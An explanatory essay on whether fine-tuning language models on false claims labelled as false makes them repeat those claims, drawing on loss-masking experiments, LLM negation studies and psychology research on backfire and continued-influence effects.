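# Can fine-tuning a language model on false claims labelled as false make it repeat them?

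## What the training does and what would count as harm

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next in a text. Its developers first train it on a large and varied collection of writing. They often then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of text to give it a skill, a manner of answering or some new facts, which is called *fine-tuning*. Sometimes developers deliberately include false claims in the chosen text. A *labelled falsehood* is a false claim accompanied by a statement that it is false. It usually also comes with a *correction*, which is text that states what is true instead. Developers hope that a model trained on a myth together with its refutation will later reject the myth.

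Training on a sentence makes a model more likely to produce that sentence, and a sentence that denounces a myth contains the myth. The worry is that the fine-tuned model might therefore state the myth more often than if the developer had left it out of the training data. Only experiments can settle whether this happens, but simple arithmetic shows where the risk would come from.

### One token at a time

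A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens to the left. The *loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability near 1 costs almost nothing, while a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9 (with natural logarithms). Over a whole text the losses add up:

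loss = − Σ log P(token | all tokens before it)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to reduce this sum. Fine-tuning normally applies the same rule to different text. The formula has no term for truth, so the calculation is the same for true and false sentences.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that each token has two roles in this process. It is first a target that the model learns to predict, and then context that the model learns to use in predicting what follows. The token's own loss covers only the first role. The distinction matters for a false claim because a developer presumably wants a model that can recognise the claim but doesn't state it unprompted.

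### The sentence in three parts

Suppose that an imaginary bridge, the Ansel Bridge, opened in 1954, and that a myth dates it to 1931. Call the myth C. A developer fine-tunes on the sentence "The claim that the Ansel Bridge opened in 1931 is false". By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of the sentence splits into three:

log P(sentence) = log P(prefix) + log P(C | prefix) + log P(verdict | prefix, C)

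The prefix is "The claim that" and the verdict is "is false". Training raises all three terms in the sum. The developer cares about the third, because raising it teaches the model to call C false once C has appeared. But raising the second makes the model more likely to write C after "The claim that".

Some invented numbers give a feel for the proportions. (For a real clause of several words the middle probability would start far lower.)

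| Part of the sentence | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with C masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C, given the prefix | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Verdict, given both | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss on the full sentence | 13.1 | 5.6 | 10.9 |

In the middle column the loss falls by 7.5, and 5.3 of that comes from the claim. The claim's larger share doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen, because the claim is harder to predict than "is false", two common words that may end every example in the set. If every sentence that opens with "The claim that" ends in "is false", the model can learn to predict the verdict from the opening words alone, without learning anything about bridges.

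The model also learns to produce C without access to the verdict, because it predicts from left to right. The only words before C are "The claim that", which could just as well begin a sentence that ends in "is true".

None of this yet amounts to harm. A user will ask "When did the Ansel Bridge open?", and the loss doesn't include the probability of C after that question. Training can change that probability only because the same weights predict C both in the training text and after the question. The update might strengthen a link between the bridge and 1931 whenever the bridge is mentioned, or it might tie 1931 to the phrase "The claim that" and leave the plain question unaffected. Meanwhile, the correction pushes the plain statement towards 1954. It remains unclear whether the rise in C carries over to a neutral question, and this can't be worked out from the chain rule.

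### How well models read "not"

There would be less reason to worry if models reliably understood "not" and "false", but early evidence suggested that they didn't. Two studies from 2019 tested BERT, a Google language model that fills in blanks in sentences. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) took sentences from psychology experiments, such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. It did much better on a handful of negated sentences that people might actually say, such as ones about whether smokers find quitting easy. Ettinger guessed that such statements are more frequent in the training text.

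Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same insensitivity to negation on a much larger set of facts. BERT's top prediction was "fly" both for what birds can do and for what they cannot. They then trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised the sentences it saw (90% accuracy) but reached only 20% on new ones. When they fine-tuned it to classify sentences as true or false, accuracy on new sentences rose to 100%. So BERT could learn negation with explicit supervision. But it learned to judge a given sentence, which resembles the third term of the chain rule, while filling in the blank correctly is closer to the second.

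In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues reported that larger versions of GPT-Neo, an open model family, were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. When the prompt stated a fact and then began its negation, the models tended to repeat the fact. On most tests of reasoning under negation, only models fine-tuned to follow instructions beat chance.

Current models do better, but by less than one might expect. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly. Across eight models, the model repeated its original answer in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. These are odd questions, and a model may sometimes treat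 the "not" as a typo. Still, models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, which gives some reason to doubt that knowing a claim well makes it easier to reject.

The word "not" does have an effect inside the models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight models on prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". Adding the negation shifted the odds towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases, but the right answer was the more likely one in only 45–58%. Attention components in the later layers promoted the familiar association and outweighed the negation. Switching them off raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

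Yoon and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Google's Gemma 3-12B on negated questions. On the kind of question it had trained on, the model then changed its answer 97% of the time, up from 58%. But it had mostly learned a few stock replacements, so it did worse than before the training on questions where the stock replacement was itself the answer to avoid.

All of these tests put the negation in the prompt, so it is available when the model answers, whereas a label in the training text is not in the prompt when a user asks a question. The results do suggest that the answer depends on whether the association or the "not" has the stronger effect. Training that makes C more probable would strengthen the association, which favours the false claim.

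### Taking the claim out of the loss

There is a direct way to remove the push on C. *Loss masking* sets the loss on chosen tokens to zero, so that the model reads them but does not train to produce them. In the bridge example, masking the claim cuts the starting loss from 13.1 to 6.2, the sum for the prefix and the verdict. Training can lower that sum without raising the claim's probability at all, as in the last column of the table. C stays readable throughout, and the model still learns to put "is false" after it. (In a real model the masked probability would drift somewhat, because the weights are shared.)

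Many developers already mask without thinking of it as a safeguard. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of a request and a good response. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* that the usual loss counts only the response. If the myth is in the user's request and the response gives only the truth, nothing trains the model to produce the myth. If the response begins "No, the bridge did not open in 1931", the training targets include the myth again. So the layout of the data may matter as much as its content. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that giving the request some weight in the loss produced the best benchmark score in 43 of 75 settings. A developer who does this would partly train the model to produce any myth in a user's request.

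In small experiments, masking has done what the formula implies. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, planted an invented email signature in 100 training emails and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model. Given the signature's opening, the model completed it in 100% of samples after ordinary training and in 0% after masking. In a second test, they masked a secret phrase that was meant to trigger a fixed notice. The model learned to respond to the phrase without learning to write it, and produced the notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% without masking.

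Models can still learn facts under this procedure, too. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on answers about invented authors. The invented authors' names appeared in 34.3% of its outputs after direct training, but in only 4.1% when the names were masked during training. The model trained with masking still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after direct training and 3.5% before fine-tuning.

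But masking only stops the model from being trained to predict a token. The model still reads the token as context. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that a model may still form substantial internal representations of masked text, and they compare masking with a stricter method that replaces the unwanted tokens with a placeholder. Yuan and colleagues corrupted about a tenth of the tokens in a pretraining corpus with plausible wrong words, then masked exactly those positions. Masking undid none of the damage to the model's predictions on clean text, while a flag in the input that marked the same tokens as unreliable undid about 40%. These numbers don't carry over to training on false claims, because the study used scattered wrong words and measured general prediction rather than belief in a myth. It does show that text outside the loss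 can still do harm as context.

### Mentioning, asserting, relying

"Repeating a false claim" covers at least three behaviours. A model may *mention* C: "Some guidebooks say 1931, but the bridge opened in 1954." It may *assert* C: "The bridge opened in 1931." Or it may *rely* on C without writing it, as when a town asks which year to book for the bridge's centenary and the model answers 2031.

Mention is mostly a matter of *salience*, which is how readily a model brings up a subject, whether or not it treats the claim as true. Some evidence suggests that a prohibition alone can raise salience. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told models not to mention a concept and found that it became more accessible right after the instruction, and more so after long or related distracting text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026)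 reports a milder result, in which a concept the model was told to suppress was less recoverable from its internal state than one the prompt plainly mentioned, but far more recoverable than one that was absent. Neither result concerns belief. A model that keeps bringing up 1931 to deny it may annoy readers, but it does not misinform them.

The distinction also affects how to read the masking experiments. Kosireddy and Lucas counted verbatim signatures, and Wang and colleagues counted names. Both counted strings, and the same method applied to the bridge would score the guidebook sentence above as a failure.

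Reliance is the hardest to catch, because searching the output for C finds nothing. Models can mishandle negation in judgements as well as facts. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models endorsed doubtful actions such as robbing a store 29% of the time when told that someone should do them, and 80% of the time when told that someone should *not*. Commercial models did this much less.

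### The exposure effect

The main measure here is the *assertion rate*, the share of answers in which the model states C as true. The quantity of interest is how much of that rate comes from having had the falsehood in the training text:

exposure effect = assertion rate after claim + correction − assertion rate after correction alone

A positive value means that the labelled falsehood did more harm than the true text alone would have. The same subtraction can be used for mentions and for reliance, and the result may change when the questions are reworded, placed inside another task or asked under pressure.

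Comparing the fine-tuned model with the untrained one can hide the harm done by the labelled falsehood. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the 1931 date is asserted in 10% of the untrained model's answers, 6% after training on the claim plus its correction, and 2% after training on the correction alone. Training on both lowers the rate by 4 points, but training on the correction alone lowers it by 8, so including the false claim removes half of the improvement.

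In Wang and colleagues' name experiment, the model printed the invented names in 57.5% of outputs before any fine-tuning, because it copied them from the questions. After direct training on answers full of those names, the figure was 34.3%, compared with 4.1% in the masked run. Training on the names therefore made the model print them more often than masking did, but a comparison with the untrained model would wrongly suggest that the training suppresses them.

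In a separate experiment on toxic text, the same researchers included the right control. They added Reddit posts containing toxic sentences to one model's training data, and only the non-toxic sentences from such posts to another's. Both models became better at predicting ordinary Reddit text than a model trained without Reddit posts, and the one trained without the toxic sentences improved slightly more. The gain therefore came from training on Reddit text, not from the toxicity. The equivalent control for a labelled falsehood is to train a model on the correction alone.

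Another run can train on the claim plus correction with the claim masked, so that the model reads the claim but isn't trained to produce it. If this model asserts C in 3% of answers, then 3 of the 4 percentage points of exposure effect come from training the model to produce the claim, and 1 comes from having the claim there to read. The runs also need to match in length and number of training steps, ideally with neutral text in place of the missing claim, or the subtraction will include the effects of those differences.

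Even a clean positive exposure effect leaves open whether the training did harm. At 6%, compared with 10% before fine-tuning, the developer's model is still better on this myth than it was. The harm is relative to training on the truth and leaving the myth out, which the developer could have done instead.

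## Experiments on people: does repeating a myth to correct it spread the myth?

Health agencies and journalists face a version of the developer's choice. They can print a myth in order to refute it, or print the truth and leave the myth out. For some years psychologists advised them to leave it out, on the strength of a few experiments in which readers later remembered refuted myths as true. Most experiments since then have failed to find that a refutation makes people believe a myth more, although its benefit often fades within a week. (Psychologists use "correction" for a bare "false" label as well as for a statement of what is true, and several of these experiments used only the label.)

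### Why repetition might matter

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Setting People Straight*, trace it to a 1945 study of wartime rumours, in which repetition was the strongest predictor of belief. They explain it by *fluency*, the ease with which people process a statement. Familiar statements are easy to process, so people take ease as a sign that they have heard a statement before and that it has some truth to it. Statements that are easy to process for other reasons also seem truer. People were more likely to accept "Osorno is a city in Chile" when the colour of the print made it easy to read, and they judged the rhyming "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies".

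*The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) cites an experiment with campus rumours in which belief rose with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, up to nine. The first few encounters therefore raise belief the most, which is one reason to worry about telling people of a myth they have never heard.

The prediction about corrections also depends on a distinction between two kinds of memory. Familiarity is fast and automatic, but it doesn't include where a statement came from. Recollection brings back the context, including whether anyone said the statement was false, but it takes effort and fades sooner. Swire and colleagues describe the information that a claim is false as a "negation tag" on the claim. When someone reads that playing Mozart to a child will not raise its IQ, they at first remember both the claim and the tag. A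 few weeks later they may have forgotten the tag, while the link between Mozart and IQ still feels familiar. If they now believe the myth more than they would have without the correction, psychologists call this a *familiarity backfire effect*.

### The studies that raised the worry

In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues showed 32 younger adults (aged 18–25) and 32 older adults (aged 71–86) health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". Each claim appeared for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false" for 1.5 seconds. Participants saw half of the claims once and half three times, always with the same verdict. Either 30 minutes or three days later, they sorted these claims and some new ones into "true", "false" and "new".

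| Share of "false" claims remembered as true | Seen once | Seen three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, after 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, after three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, after three days | 24% | 14% |

Warning people three times rather than once that a claim was false helped younger adults remember this after both half an hour and three days. It helped older adults after half an hour, but made them worse after three days. Since the extra warnings helped at first, the older adults had evidently taken them in and must have later forgotten that the claims were false. They mostly erred by remembering false claims as true. Of the true claims they had seen three times, they remembered only 19% as false.

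In a second experiment, the researchers held the verdict back. Some participants saw a claim twice with question marks beside it and learned only on the third showing that it was false. Twenty minutes later, the older adults called 35% of these claims true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen once. When the verdict came with every showing, repetition helped both age groups. A label may therefore do less good once a claim is already familiar. (Popular myths put a language model in a similar position, since its first training may contain many unlabelled copies before fine-tuning supplies the label.)

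The most widely cited evidence comes from an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which *Setting People Straight* summarises. Some participants read a flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control that contrasted "myths" and "facts" about flu vaccination, others read a version with only the facts, and a control group read neither. Right after reading the full flyer, people called 4% of the myths true and 3% of the facts false. Thirty minutes later they called 15% of the myths true, while errors about the facts stayed at 2%. By then they also viewed vaccination less favourably than the control group did, and had less intention of getting vaccinated. The facts-only flyer improved both attitudes and intentions, immediately and after the delay.

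These striking results are weaker evidence of backfire than they look. Swire and colleagues point out that the flyer summary omits how many of the myths the control group believed. If people who had read nothing believed 30% of them (an invented figure), then 15% after reading the flyer would be a success. The drop in attitudes was measured against a control group, but vaccination is contentious, and some readers may have been defending a view they already held rather than responding to the myths' familiarity.

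The 2005 study had no such baseline either. All its health claims were true, because the researchers did not want to teach anyone false medicine. Every warning that a claim was false was therefore wrong, and some participants may have distrusted the warnings. I doubt distrust alone explains why three warnings did worse than one only in older adults and only after three days. The memory account fits that pattern better. But the study compared three warnings with one, so it doesn't show what people would have believed with no warning.

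The advice to avoid repeating myths spread anyway. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that false information is better left alone, and Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) urged communicators to focus on making the truth easy to process. The first *Debunking Handbook*, a 2011 guide by Cook and Lewandowsky, recommended not mentioning the myth at all. Lewandowsky later wrote on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World that it is better to say that vaccinations save many lives than to say it is a myth that they cause autism.

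### Experiments with a baseline

Swire and colleagues argued that "backfire" should mean that a correction leaves people believing a myth more than they did before, or more than people who were never corrected. They asked 93 students to rate their belief in 20 common myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10. After each rating, the students read a verdict on whether the claim was true, either alone or with three or four sentences of explanation. The verdict without an explanation stated the claim twice more, to make it as familiar as possible. The students rated all the claims again immediately, after half an hour or after a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 109 people aged 50 to 87 and added a three-week delay.

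Average belief in the myths started at about 6 in both groups, fell after the correction and stayed below its starting level, even after three weeks in the older group. Among the students, belief in only one myth was higher a week later than at the start, and only when they were told it was false without an explanation. Their belief that cancer screening is greatly beneficial rose from 5.04 to 5.33. Explaining why a myth was false produced more lasting change than just saying so, except in people over 65.

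But belief in the myths did rise again between half an hour and a week after the correction, while belief in the facts stayed as high as it had been after they were affirmed. The memory account predicts this difference. People who forget that a fact was affirmed still find it familiar, so they still accept it. With a refuted myth, familiarity increases belief while remembering the correction reduces it, so belief rises as the correction is forgotten. The process behind the worry is therefore probably real, but in this experiment it only reduced the benefit of the correction.

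Some earlier studies may have found a rise because of how they measured belief. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed those measures. According to a blog post, The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), 81% of the backfire effects in that review rested on a single question. Answers to a single question drift. Someone who gives a myth 2 out of 10 on Monday might give it 4 on Friday for no particular reason, and people with unusually low first scores will tend to score higher the second time. Without a control group that answers twice and receives no correction, researchers can mistake this drift for backfire. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory updating* (2022) also describes the review as finding that familiarity backfire often results from unreliable measures and missing control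 groups.

Pluviano and colleagues reported in 2017 that a list of vaccine myths and facts left people with more false beliefs a week later than unrelated health leaflets did. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, reran the study with 380 people instead of 120 and seven questions for each belief instead of one. They also added a group that read the ten myths with a label but no facts, the format they thought most likely to backfire. No group believed the myths more than the control group did, or more than it had at the start, either immediately or a week later. The list of myths and facts reduced false beliefs.

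The myths-only group is the closest human case to a falsehood that is labelled as false but not corrected, so its result is somewhat reassuring. But the myths were well known, and most participants had presumably heard them before, so one more repetition should add little familiarity.

### Claims that people had never heard

If correcting a myth spreads it, the effect should be most likely to appear with new claims, because the correction is then the reader's first encounter with the myth. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three online experiments with 1,718 participants in total. They picked six false and six true claims that almost nobody in a separate sample had heard of, and presented them in the style of social media posts. A fact-check repeated the claim and added only "TRUE" with a green tick or "FALSE"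 with a red cross.

The main measure was a set of indirect questions, in which participants rated statements that would follow from a claim without seeing the claim again. This is close to what the previous section called *relying* on a claim. The questions were indirect because asking people whether they believe a claim shows it to them, which spoils the comparison with people who have never seen it. After these questions, participants rated how much they believed the claims themselves. The table gives the average score for the false claims on the indirect questions, where 10 means reasoning fully in line with the claim.

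| Experiment and conditions | Never saw the claim | Saw it only with a "FALSE" label |
|---|---|---|
| 1: after one week | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2: immediately | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 2: after one week | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3: after one week, easy side task while reading | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3: after one week, hard side task while reading | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire effect on the indirect questions but none on direct ratings of belief (4.39 against 4.38). A larger repeat found no backfire effect. In the third experiment, participants memorised dot patterns while they read, to test whether distracted readers would remember the claim but forget the label. The label still lowered reliance on the claim a week later when the pattern was easy, but made no difference when it was hard. The combined indirect scores were about nine times more likely if there was no backfire effect than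 if there was one.

In the second experiment, the label cut the score by well over a point right after reading, but a week later that reduction had disappeared completely. People who had seen the same claims without a label scored 5.51 after a week, half a point above people who had never seen them. The label therefore did some lasting good, because it offset the boost from exposure alone and left people about where they would have been if they had never seen the claims.

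The results differed for true claims. In the second experiment, "TRUE" labels still raised direct belief by nearly two points after a week, with no significant loss since the first day, but their effect on answers to the indirect questions had shrunk. Ecker and colleagues suggest that the indirect questions did little to remind people of the fact-check. Similarly, a model might apply the label when a question quotes the myth but not when it only concerns the same subject.

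### Denials that come out of nowhere

The main contrary finding comes from two experiments by Autry and Duarte (2021), which *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) describes. Participants read a story of several paragraphs. In some versions, a character saw a blue car, and the story later said that the car was not blue. In others, the story denied that the car was blue without having mentioned a blue car earlier. People who read only the denial then relied more on the idea that the car was blue than people who had read nothing about its colour.

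Autry and Duarte attributed the difference between their result and earlier null results to the kind of denial used. Linguists call a negation *licensed* if it counters something the reader already believes or can readily imagine someone believing. "The robber was not Black" is licensed because it counters a stereotype. A post that states a claim and then stamps it "FALSE" also contains a licensed denial, because it supplies the claim first. "The car was not blue" has no such background, so readers have to work out why anyone would say it, and that extra processing might make the blue car more familiar.

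Prike and colleagues suspected that readers were drawing an inference from the odd denials instead of relying on familiarity. Some of the denied details were trivial (a table that "was not square"), and people don't normally deny things that nobody has suggested. A reader who assumes that the writer had a point may conclude that there was some reason to think the car was blue. The finding may also have been a fluke, since it came from a single story and was no longer significant in Autry and Duarte's second experiment, which used a wider range of stories.

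To find out, Prike and colleagues wrote news reports that denied a particular cause of an event, and tested them beforehand to make sure the denials didn't sound strange. One report said that a football team had left out its star player, and that this was not because of a failed drug test. In the first experiment, 276 people answered open questions about the reports. Those who saw only the denial did not mention the denied cause significantly more often than those who saw nothing about a cause. The second experiment had 604 participants and used rating scales. The denial on its own reduced reliance on the false cause immediately but had no effect after a week, when the data favoured "no difference" by about 12 to 1.

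The third experiment used reports in which readers had reason to doubt the denial, such as a city spokesperson insisting that a new stadium had not caused the budget deficit. This time the open answers showed a backfire effect. One participant reasoned that because officials said it was not the arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena". The same people also answered rating scales about the same reports, and those showed no such effect, with odds of about 9 to 1 against one. Prike and colleagues warn that open answers can mislead here. People who haven't read about a particular cause will almost never think of it, so the baseline is near zero and the score can only go up.

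In Autry and Duarte's experiment, unlike those with null results, the denial was unexpected, the denied detail had little bearing on the story, and no label was set apart from the claim. Prike and colleagues did not directly vary how odd the denial was, so their explanation remains a plausible guess, but it may also be relevant to training data. A developer who invents a myth in order to refute it writes an unexpected denial, because in ordinary text people mostly deny claims that someone has made. A model could learn that pattern from its training data without having anything like human memory, although none of these experiments tests whether it does.

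### Whether to print the myth at all

Most of the experiments above compare a correction with no correction. To measure the exposure effect, an experiment has to compare people who read the myth and the truth with people who read only the truth.

The unpublished flyer study made this comparison, at least for attitudes and intentions, and the facts-only version did better. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick report the opposite result from a later study, in which Cameron and colleagues (2013) tested several flu-vaccine leaflets, including the same myths-and-facts flyer, and measured what people knew a week later. Every version reduced misconceptions, but the myths-and-facts flyer did best and the facts-only leaflet did worst. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky likewise found in 2017 that a correction worked better when it repeated the false claim. For people, then, the exposure effect may well be negative,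 meaning that including the myth helps.

The usual explanation is that readers who see the myth and the correction together notice the conflict and revise what they believed. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) supports the same general idea, as its title indicates. This benefit may not carry over to fine-tuning, because people only read the myth, while ordinary fine-tuning also trains the model to write it. The human results do remove one argument for expecting harm, the claim that repeating a myth to deny it is known to backfire in people.

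Advice to communicators has changed accordingly. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook, Ecker and 19 other researchers, says that backfire effects occur only occasionally and that fear of them should not stop people from debunking. One of the 19 is Newman, who had helped write the 2016 advice against repetition. Swire and colleagues recommend explaining why the myth is wrong, repeating important corrections because their effects wear off, and giving most of the space to the facts.

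Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick say the old advice never to repeat a myth is unwarranted, but they would still avoid repeating a myth more often than the correction needs. They also worry about a kind of repetition that none of these experiments measured. For example, an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming but still leave them thinking of climate policy in terms of taxes.

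## Experiments on people: why corrected claims still shape reasoning

After a false claim is corrected, people can believe it less but still rely on it more than people who never encountered it. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. It can occur even when people understand the correction and can repeat it when asked. Unlike the backfire effect, in which a correction increases belief in the claim, it can occur even when the correction mostly works.

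### The warehouse fire

Many experiments on the effect use a version of a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988 and that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan adapted. The story is a booklet of short messages, one to a page, about a fire at a stationery warehouse. A fire captain suggests that the fire began with a short circuit in a closet. A police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages describe thick oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain. In a later message, the investigator reports that the closet had been empty.

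Readers then summarise the story, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task and fill in a questionnaire. Ten of the questions require an inference. Two examples are "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" An answer counts as relying on the false claim if it draws on the paint, the gas or somebody's carelessness.

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave each of 64 students one of three versions of a text. The control group read from the start that a closet was empty.

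| Average per reader | Closet always empty | Claim, corrected on the next page | Claim, corrected several pages later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers relying on the claim | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Direct references to paint or gas | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Over 90% of the readers in each corrected group recalled the correction, and the pattern was the same without those who didn't.

The readers in the middle column found the correction when they turned the page, before they had read about the smoke or the explosions. They had almost no time to draw conclusions from the claim, so they must have used the paint to explain the smoke and explosions after learning that there was no paint. This result was surprising because psychologists had suspected that people draw conclusions before the correction arrives and then fail to correct them all. Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*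 (1994), the article that most later studies cite, reports the same result.

The control group read the truth without the falsehood, so comparing the groups measures the exposure effect, which is clearly positive here. The effect seemed to be negative in the leaflet study at the end of the previous section. The most likely reason for the difference is that the leaflet presented its myths as myths, whereas the investigator first reports the paint as a fact. A labelled falsehood is more like the leaflet in this respect.

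Two experiments from Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, come closer to testing a labelled falsehood. As Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe them in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, the control group never read the first message about the paint but did read the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to paint and gas as often as people who had read both messages. The denial alone may have given them the idea. Or the correction may have worked completely, and people asked about a smoky warehouse fire may think of paint anyway. Neither experiment had a group that read nothing about paint, so they can't separate these explanations. Prike and colleagues mostly found that denials on their own did no harm, so the second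 explanation is at least as plausible.

Laurent and colleagues also reran the original comparison with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the claim, while the control group gave 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would give. The two groups remembered the story equally well. The difference in points was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

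### Supplying another cause

In their next experiment Johnson and Seifert varied what came with the correction. Some readers learned only that the closet had been empty. Others also learned that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggested arson. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, give these averages for 81 students:

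| What the reader saw | Answers relying on paint or gas | Answers pointing to arson | Direct references to paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then "empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, then "empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, no claim | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference to people's inferences. Adding another cause removed most of the reliance on the paint, and these readers named arson about as often as people who had never read about the paint. The difference between the bottom two rows is again an exposure effect, of half an answer for reliance on the paint but almost three answers for direct references to it. Readers given another cause still mentioned the paint without adding that it wasn't there.

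In later experiments, corrections that offer no alternative to the false claim have worked better. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) varied how directly a correction referred to the false claim and whether it offered an alternative. A direct correction without an alternative cut references to the claim by 1.9 per reader, and one with an alternative cut them by 2.5. A vague correction worked as well as a direct one if it came with an alternative, but had no effect without one.

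However, not all additional information makes a correction more effective. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers found that explaining how the falsehood had arisen, through an honest error or a deliberate lie, worked no better than simply calling the claim false. Such a correction would explain where the paint story came from but not what caused the explosions.

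### Why the claim survives

That points to the first of three explanations, that the correction leaves a *gap*. Readers build an account of what caused what, and the paint explains much of it. If they drop the paint, they have no other explanation for the fumes and explosions, so they go back to it.

Johnson and Seifert tested this against a simpler explanation, that people reason from whatever the text mentions. One group read that the manager of a shop across the street had raised the alarm, and that the shop sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Of these readers, 80% remembered what the shop sold. But the group gave an average of only 1.13 answers based on paint and gas, compared with 3.40 from people who had read the claim about the closet and its correction. Mentioning paint and gas had little influence on people's reasoning when it didn't help explain the fire.

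People may even use such a claim knowingly. In six experiments with 1,446 participants, *To be continued* found that people often relied on a claim they recognised as misleading, citing its relevance and explanatory value. Corrected claims also seem to have less influence when there is less to explain. *Did he or didn't he?* tested retracted statements about a man's character, such as a claim that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and found only mixed evidence that they continued to affect people's impressions of him.

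A second explanation is that people *retrieve* the claim from memory more easily than its correction, as in the memory account of backfire. This fits well with Swire and colleagues' finding that belief in myths gradually returns as corrections fade. It also fits with *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), which found that simple reminders made the effect of corrections last longer.

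The warehouse results are harder to explain as a failure to retrieve the correction. Readers who learned of the arson recalled the correction less often than those who got it alone (75% against 95%), yet they relied on the paint much less. But people remember a correction more easily when asked about corrections than while explaining toxic fumes, so the high recall figures don't rule out a failure of retrieval. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who were given a detailed description of the effect in advance were less prone to it but not fully protected, which supports both explanations a little.

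The remaining possibility is that people store the correction without properly integrating it into their picture of the event. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory of this kind, in which new information connects with old only when both are active in the mind at the same time. This theory would explain why a correction can work better when it repeats the false claim, as the previous section reported.

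*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) directly compares the integration and retrieval explanations. Its 435 participants read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One source blamed a drug company for dumping chemicals, and another later withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a reliable journalist or a blogger with a record of misleading posts. Some participants learned about the source's reliability just before each statement, and others only after they had read the statement and answered questions about the situation. Everyone rated the accusation at least 45 minutes later.

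A source's credibility should matter whenever people learn of it if the effect arises when they answer, but only if they learn of it early if the effect arises while they read. Hey and colleagues found that credibility changed the final ratings only when readers knew it beforehand. Readers' answers partway through the story accounted for all of the first source's influence on the final ratings and part of the second's. This is good evidence that much of the effect comes from how people take in the correction, although some results fitted neither explanation.

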